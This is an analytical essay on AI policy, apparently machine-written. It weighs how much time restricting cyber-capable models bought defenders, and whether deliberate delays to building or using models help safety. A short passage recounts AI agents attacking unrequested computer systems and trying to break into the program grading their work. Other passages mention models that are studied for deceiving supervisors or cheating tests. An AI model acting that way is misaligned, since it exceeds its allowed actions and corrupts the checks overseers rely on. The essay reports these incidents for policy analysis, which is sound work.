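The gap is shorter on general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability before release, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026). This reduction may explain some of the difference.

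Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters in November. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, defenders' head start at this level of ability lasted about seven months from the April announcement. IAPS had predicted in spring that Chinese models would reach Mythos's level by November or sooner. But the main reason for Glasswing was the ability to find unknown flaws in real software. That is a different skill from completing simulated attacks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may be weaker at it.

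The lag has shrunk in months since 2025, but the leading models have also been improving faster. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every D months, and open-weight models trail by L months, the leading models are ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D).

AISI's older estimates, a lag of 6 to 10 months and a doubling time of 8 months, give a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. Its newer estimates, a lag of 4 to 7 months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, give a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. This rough calculation suggests that defenders with access to the best models have kept about the same advantage in ability. Maintainers who repair code in their spare time have lost some of their advantage, because they need time to make repairs and the lag is now shorter.

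### How many flaws could maintainers fix in time?

Maintainers fixed 532 of the flaws reported by Anthropic between May 22 and November 2, or about 23 a week. The dashboard's September figure suggests that the pace changed little over that period. On November 2, 4,458 reported flaws had no known fix. If a share q of them really need one, clearing the list takes

4,458q ÷ 23 weeks.

| Share of reports that need a fix | Time to clear the list |
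|---|---|
| All | 45 months |
| Half | 22 months |
| A quarter | 11 months |

All of these are longer than AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months. Maintainers would finish within seven months only if fewer than about one report in six needed a fix. In Stenberg's results for curl, the share is between 18% (six of 34) and 44% (if all nine undecided reports turn out to be real), so even one of the best-examined projects exceeds that threshold.

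The calculation assumes that maintainers keep the same pace and that no new reports arrive, although Anthropic was sending about 150 a week. It also treats all flaws as equally important. If maintainers fix the worst flaws first, which Anthropic tries to encourage by reporting those first, the danger could fall much faster than the number of unfixed flaws. That number would also be lower than calculated if maintainers have made fixes that Anthropic missed.

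A released fix helps only those who install it. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations with industrial control systems, such as those in factories and power plants. Only 15% of them installed fixes at least monthly. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) argues that open-weight models make this delay more dangerous, because attackers can learn of a flaw from the published fix.

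IAPS also cites figures in which the average time from a flaw's publication to its first confirmed use by attackers fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours by April 2026. The recent average is almost certainly too low, because the data can't yet include flaws published this spring that attackers will first use years from now. Still, a home user whose browser updates itself is much better off than a water company that updates its equipment once a quarter.

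### Well used, or partly wasted?

The case that defenders used the time well rests mainly on Glasswing's partners. Companies behind the most widely used operating systems, browsers and cloud services had the model months before any attacker could download an equivalent, and when one of them fixes a flaw, the fix can protect hundreds of millions of people. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Most of the benefit would not appear in the open-source figures.

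By November, VulnCheck knew of only two cases in which attackers had used one of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Garrity concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the low number is not enough to show whether it did. Maintainers usually fix a flaw before its details become public, so the number would also be low if the programme had worked.

A wave of serious flaws in widely used software became public in late October, including in PHP, a language that runs many websites. People in the industry called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when the risks from AI began to materialise, but also sees the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people were trying to repair the internet. OpenSSF, a foundation that supports open-source security, argues in *The PHP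 Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) that shared software needs steady investment as well as fixes after each scare.

Tom Uren (2026) is more sceptical in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an unwinnable battle and that governments should focus on securing systems. His examples include a hacker of limited skill who used two older public models to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten breaches of their rules. Holding back Mythos Preview could not stop attacks like these because they did not need it.

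This is a good argument against relying on restriction for long, but a weaker one against a delay of a few months. Securing systems takes time, which is why Toner recommends short delays. The better criticism is that some of the people who most needed the time could not use it. IAPS noted that the first group of partners did not appear to include the main makers of industrial control equipment. Thousands of confirmed flaws were still waiting at Anthropic in November, and many volunteers had more reports than they could read.

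A longer delay alone would have achieved little for those volunteers. At 23 fixes a week, they would have completed about 300 more in three extra months. Paying enough people to double that pace from late May would have produced more than 500 extra fixes by November, without a longer delay.

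## Does the delay help safety work or store up a sudden change?

Anthropic chose to give defenders a few months' delay with Claude Mythos Preview. Nobody planned most of the other delays, such as waits for a billing code or for tidier company records. Researchers disagree about whether these unplanned delays are beneficial, because the models keep improving during them.

### Harm comes with use, and use is slow

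Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that the delay helps. They call AI a "normal technology" but don't mean to dismiss it, since they compare it to electricity. They explained their argument in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. After a company develops a new ability, it builds the ability into a product, people learn to use it, and organisations and laws slowly adapt. They argue that benefits and harms come from using AI rather than developing it, and that each step gives people a chance to influence the result. They therefore worry less than many researchers about how fast the models improve. In a talk for a World Bank conference, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expected AI's transformative effects to take decades. He concluded in the slides that, on catastrophic risks, "we have work to do but we're on track".

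Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is about what people do with AI once they have it. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but took roughly another year to reach 200 million. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first users were largely curious people trying something new. However, ChatGPT's growth later picked up again.

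The argument depends on people using the time well. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe what people could do. They distinguish controlling which AI systems exist or who can get them from adapting to systems that are already available. Like Helen Toner, they expect controls to weaken as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

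Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptation by where it interrupts the harm. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or riskier to attempt, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away passwords. The company can make the staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train them to recognise such emails (defence), and keep some false documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful (remedy). The table gives some of their other examples.

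| Threat | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made fakes mislead voters | Make election interference a crime | Record where a photo came from and who edited it | Investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the election |
| Terrorists use AI to attack power or water systems | Agree internationally to track and prosecute attackers | Use AI to find and fix security flaws | Give hospitals backup power |
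| Institutions hand important decisions to AI | Restrict automation in high-stakes roles until it has proved trustworthy | Require human approval for some decisions | Remove a harmful AI system from its role |

Bernardi and colleagues offer these as examples of how to look for measures, without judging how likely each threat is or how well each measure would work. Many of the measures need a law, a treaty or new equipment, so they take far longer than a software update. A slow spread of AI would give more time to put them in place, so Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release their most advanced systems in stages.

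### From unused computers to unused abilities

The word "overhang" first referred to hardware. Researchers worried that computers might become powerful enough for human-level AI years before anyone knew how to program it. Whoever found the right program could then run many copies of it immediately, because the machines would already exist. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called this situation a "computing overhang" in 2012, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a "hardware overhang" in *Superintelligence* (2014).

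In 2023 this became an argument about whether to slow AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that developing advanced AI sooner would probably mean a slower takeoff, because there would be less unused computing power. A month later, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Some critics answered that chips and methods would keep improving during the pause, so the first company to resume could make a bigger jump.

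By then people had also started applying the word to models. Users kept finding that language models could do more than their developers had noticed, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called this a "capability overhang". OpenAI later used the phrase more broadly when it compared heavy and typical ChatGPT users.

The change of meaning matters for safety. A hardware overhang becomes dangerous only after a scientific discovery, which is hard to predict. With unused capability, the model already exists, and a new interface or a change in the law might be enough to bring that capability into use. But because the model exists, researchers can test it and learn some of what it can do before many people use it.

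### One large obstacle or twelve small ones

A toy example shows when unused capability would come into use suddenly (all the numbers are invented). Suppose AI's ability doubles every four months, and one law keeps everyone on the system they had at the start. After twelve months the law changes and everyone switches to the newest system. The ability in use jumps by a factor of

2^(12/4) = 8.

Now suppose there are twelve small obstacles instead, each holding back one-twelfth of the work, and one of them disappears each month. Once a part of the work is free, it always uses the newest system. After k months, the average ability in use is

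(k/12) × 2^(k/4) + (1 − k/12).

| Month | Newest system | In use, with one large obstacle | In use, with twelve small obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 11 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| 12 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Both cases end at 8, but with small obstacles the ability in use never rises by more than about 28% in a month. People would see it nearly double in the first half of the year and could start to react. Even this gradual rise eventually becomes faster than that of the technology, which improves by 19% a month, because the obstacles are disappearing at the same time.

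The size of the jump depends on how many times the technology's ability doubles during the delay. A technology whose ability doubled every ten years would need a thirty-year delay to produce the same eightfold jump. The long delays in adopting electric motors and dial telephones are therefore a poor guide to how much change a short delay in using AI could store up.

The example exaggerates how sudden the change would be, because it assumes everyone switches on the day the law changes. Real users have to learn what the new system can do, and removing one obstacle often exposes another. An eightfold increase in ability may also have much less than eight times the effect, as the research speeds at Anthropic suggest.

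Both patterns appear in the AI cases, and a sudden change is most likely where one decision removes the same obstacle for everyone. Very few people used reasoning models while they had to select one themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically. That was a small overhang, which one company removed with a product update. A change in Medicare's rule that a doctor must read each scan could have a much larger effect, because the rule applies across the United States. Ordinary firms each have their own problems with records, skills and security, and will solve them at different times.

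Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point about government controls in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that a policy of keeping dangerous models out of people's hands relies on a single point of control, so one breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat it. If governments had not strengthened other defences in the meantime, they write, the damage would be "that much greater when the dam eventually breaks". This overhang argument is consistent with their usual view that slow adoption is helpful, because the natural delays they describe come from many obstacles rather than one.

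### Dangers that do not wait for adoption

A delay protects people only from harms that need the missing complement. A hospital cannot misdiagnose thousands of patients with software it has not installed, and a company cannot replace its accountants with an agent that has no access to its accounts. A criminal with a capable model faces fewer obstacles. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in their 2026 essay, writing that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

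Some attacks depend on complements. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can deliberately keep these complements scarce, for example by requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, this is avoidance. Hacking needs little beyond a computer and an internet connection, so defenders have less to withhold.

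Kapoor and Narayanan are still fairly optimistic about defending against hacking, because software has been better than people at finding some kinds of flaws for years. The tools were free, and defenders made them a standard way of testing software even though attackers had them too. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes in security were not smooth. For a time, 15-year-olds could take major shopping sites and search engines offline. The earlier flaw-finding tools also needed experts to run them and interpret the results, whereas a model that can carry out an attack from a short instruction could help many more people launch one.

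AI companies can also use their own models without waiting for anyone else. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, treats this as the most important exception. In that scenario, models speed up AI research, which produces better models, until AI far exceeds human ability. This process, called recursive self-improvement, would happen inside AI companies before most of the economy had adopted AI, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not delay it.

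Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much of what limits AI's power lies outside the AI system. A model that redesigns itself still cannot produce a hospital's permission or a year of results from patients. In September 2025 they wrote that AI companies were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but added in a footnote that if it happened, their own views would be more likely to be wrong. A year later, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and had drastically sped up progress since about that summer. Amodei runs Anthropic, which benefits from a reputation for powerful models, but the company's own records also show AI doing a rapidly growing share of its research.

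Amodei also describes a harm that did not depend on customers adopting anything. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is a personal judgement, but the incident is good evidence that some harms can occur while a company is still working with a model, before the slow steps that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

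### What safety researchers can learn without real use

In his 2023 essay, Altman also gave the standard argument for releasing AI gradually. If companies put weaker systems into use first, people can find the problems while the stakes are lower, and governments have time to respond to something they have seen. A company that worked in private for years and then released a very powerful system would give nobody this experience.

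The poor record of predictions about AI's social effects supports this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most observers were surprised by the harm from AI companions and from chatbots' tendency to agree with users. Many people had expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, but by September 2025 that had not happened in the way they feared. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, published predictions for the next five years. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about society were mostly wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo has accepted. Good forecasters may therefore be able to predict when a capability will arrive without knowing which defences it will require.

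Real use teaches people little unless somebody measures the results. Hundreds of hospitals installed Epic's first sepsis model before outside researchers showed how many cases it missed. Waymo's expansion produced better evidence because regulators required companies to report crashes. A gradual release can help safety only if somebody measures the results and the company can withdraw the system when something goes wrong, which it cannot do with an open-weight model.

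Other safety work needs a capable model but not a large number of users. Researchers inside the company that built a model can study whether it deceives its supervisors or cheats on tests. Amodei thinks extra time is more useful for this kind of work now than it was in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them to make later ones safe was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Amodei considers today's models an almost endless source of insight and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

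The comparison with bacteria explains why a pause in 2023 might have achieved little, but it may also apply now. If later models fail in ways that today's cannot, researchers will again be studying the wrong models. The incident with the agents suggests that today's models already have some of the relevant faults, which supports Amodei's argument, but nobody has shown that a year or two would be enough to correct them.

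Delaying public use and delaying work on stronger models have different effects on what people learn. If a company keeps a model from the public, its researchers can still study it, but nobody learns how millions of people will behave with it. If the company delays building the next model instead, both kinds of learning can continue with the current one.

### Who uses the time?

The historical record on preparing for known risks is discouraging. Bernardi and colleagues point out that people understood the harm from smoking for decades before governments did much to reduce it. They describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. Adaptation can fail because too few people know about the risk, because institutions lack the money or skills to act, or because countries do not coordinate.

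Before AI was good at finding software flaws, the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H had begun funding ways to protect infrastructure from AI with that ability. Bernardi and colleagues mentioned this work in May 2024, nearly two years before Mythos Preview. Despite the early warning, there were still too few people to make repairs when the model arrived, and the volunteers who maintained open-source software could not keep up with the reports of flaws.

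Kapoor and Narayanan think American governments have neglected such preparation because it needs many organisations to act together. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and somebody has to help schools and hospitals that have no security staff. Decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have made this difficult. Restricting a few AI companies is easier because the president can often do it alone. It also feels fair, since the burden falls on the companies that created the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restrictions can gain a few months at most, and want governments to spend that time on wider defences.

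In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also complains that institutions are slow. He wants to slow AI down as well, while Kapoor and Narayanan mainly want to make government faster. If institutions are as slow as both accounts suggest, a delay of a few weeks will do little to help governments pass a new law, but it could give a company enough time to fix its own software.

An uneventful delay may even reduce the pressure to prepare. Most road-safety rules followed visible accidents, but a dangerous capability that nobody is using causes none, so officials with other urgent problems can reasonably put off preparing. Tests of unreleased models can partly replace this missing experience if someone outside the company sees the results.

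A company that slows down may also lose to a rival. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that the world did not yet have the technical and political tools to do this. They were asking for the ability to buy time, and their statement did not specify how long a delay should be or exactly what people should finish during it.

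### Can AI supply its own complements?

If AI can do much of the surrounding work itself, as Strowger's telephone switch could not, the delays seen with earlier technologies will overstate how long AI takes to spread. The AI Futures Project argues that AI is already easier to adopt than older software because it is general and can work from ordinary instructions, so a lawyer might consult it much like a paralegal. People can start using it without waiting for their employer, sometimes against the employer's rules. The group cites studies in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year.

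Narayanan and Kapoor cite a much lower figure for doctors. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys must have asked different questions or reached very different doctors, so neither figure shows how deeply medicine relies on chatbots. Both figures are also too old to describe late 2026. But even the lower figure supports part of the AI Futures Project's argument, since those doctors did not have to wait for their hospital to buy a diagnostic system.

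The AI Futures Project also argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace of change, so it should not be judged by cautious institutions. This is convincing for software companies, where a fast firm can take a slow one's customers, but less so for hospitals, whose patients cannot easily move to one with looser rules. However, the main danger in the group's scenario requires only AI companies, the government and the military to adopt AI quickly.

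Some complements are work that AI can increasingly do, such as connecting software, cleaning up records or writing instructions. Anthropic uses Claude to check Claude's code, and shopping agents learned to use ordinary web pages before most shops had built special connections. Other complements are decisions that other people or institutions have to make. Becoming more capable did not get agents Amazon's permission, and reading a scan more accurately does not change who is liable for a mistake.

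Narayanan and Kapoor expect the second kind to cause most of the delay. They give the example of American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it back. In law, for example, both sides can use AI to produce more documents, which may give the courts more work without benefiting anyone.

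The AI Futures Project replies that sufficiently advanced AI could influence those decisions too, for example by persuading officials to remove rules that hold it back. No present case comes close to testing this. In a milder version that needs no superhuman persuasion, AI would help a company prepare a permit application or gather safety evidence faster. Officials would still decide, but they would have fewer reasons to wait. AI could therefore shorten many delays without removing all of them, and those that remained would increasingly come from decisions people had deliberately kept for themselves.

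### Delays in building models and delays in using them

In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed several ways to slow AI down deliberately. It outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies, and would limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian countries might build advanced AI first.

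Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, which gives the main reasons as better security for the model's parameters and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the post, says that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety, which suggests that it meant to use the time for safety work.

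Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes a separate promise from the company. For 14 days after training a model that is more capable than any before it, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggests that a law should start with 60 to 90 days. During this time, people could test the model but not yet use it to help build its successor.

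In December, the AI Futures Project used its own model of AI progress to estimate these delays (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

| Deliberate delay | What it holds back | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
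|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks before training one model | Building | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | |
| 14 days after training each new model | Use in AI research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days after training each new model | Use in AI research | About 2 months later, and about 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

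In these estimates, the six-week training delay slows progress by only two or three days, or 5 to 7% of its length, because other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The waits after training have more effect because they apply to every new model. But even a 60-day wait would not come close to stopping researchers' work, since they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. There is a lot of uncertainty around the medians, and for the longer wait Lifland generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock's agreement is not independent confirmation, since they used the same model.

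If these figures are roughly right, the proposals would not provide the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days (126 ÷ 60). At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months after each model. The wait might need to be even longer, because the delay gained per day of waiting falls from about 2.6 days with a 14-day wait (37 ÷ 14) to 2.1 with a 60-day wait.

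Häggström objects that the proposal would slow development only slightly, and compares it to driving towards a cliff in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. If six more generations of Claude separate today's models from dangerous ones, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days at most, since research would continue during each wait.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is measuring how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors rather than how much time it gives the world. A delay by one company acting alone can be a large setback for that company and still give the world little time, which is a good argument for rules that apply to every company. The estimate of two or three days also leaves out part of what Anthropic wanted from the delay. If six weeks of work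 makes the next model much harder to steal, the delay is useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) points out that pausing training can create an overhang of its own, because researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime and the next model can use all of them at once. The paper therefore proposes letting training continue but delaying use inside the company. A developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model, then wait a fixed number of days before using that version for anything except safety tests. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some faults appear only in long tasks or when many agents work together.

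A 90-day wait stores up less sudden change than it might seem to. In the toy example, ability doubles every four months, so a model that has waited 90 days is behind the newest one by a factor of about 2^(3/4), or 1.7. Because every model waits the same 90 days, researchers keep getting better models about three months late, and the gap stays at 1.7 instead of growing to 8 over a year. They would get the difference all at once only if the rule ended suddenly. A ban with no fixed end is more likely to produce a large jump, because the gap grows every month until the ban ends.

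Governments can also delay public use. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, reports that the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Such an order keeps a model from customers and some attackers, but does not by itself slow research inside the company.

### A few months or many years?

Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks safety needs many years of slower progress. No country could provide this alone, because America's lead over China is much shorter. The AI Futures Project proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Amodei's objection about authoritarian countries therefore applies only partly to Lifland's plan, though the two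 still disagree about whether to stop first and negotiate afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control advanced AI without a scientific breakthrough and without first making sure that it shares human goals. If so, years of delay for alignment research would be a poor use of a slowdown, and governments should put most of their effort into defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. The incident Amodei describes is awkward for this view because it involved agents that a leading company had failed to control. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this calls for better controls, such as stricter limits on internet access, which do not take years to install.

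Critics also object to treating today's slow adoption as evidence about later years. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first", but denies that this makes AI an ordinary technology. The AI Futures Project illustrates the point with Everest, which has no sudden breaks when measured a millimetre at a time but is still too steep to ski down. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about adoption so far cannot rule out a much steeper rise later.

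The AI Futures Project's position is hard to test because its scenario takes place mainly inside AI companies, so slow adoption in most of the economy does not count against it. Measurements inside those companies would be more informative. If AI does most of the research for a year and progress barely speeds up, there is probably a bottleneck that better models do not remove. If progress keeps accelerating while the rest of the economy changes slowly, delays elsewhere do not protect against what those companies build.

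Narayanan and Kapoor want to set up a test for the wider economy by turning HAL, their leaderboard for AI agents, into a warning system that shows when agents become capable of transforming a particular field. They accept that reaching such a threshold would put their argument under much more pressure. If use then stayed low for years, that would be strong evidence that other obstacles matter more than ability, while a rapid rise would suggest that the agents' limited ability had been the main obstacle.
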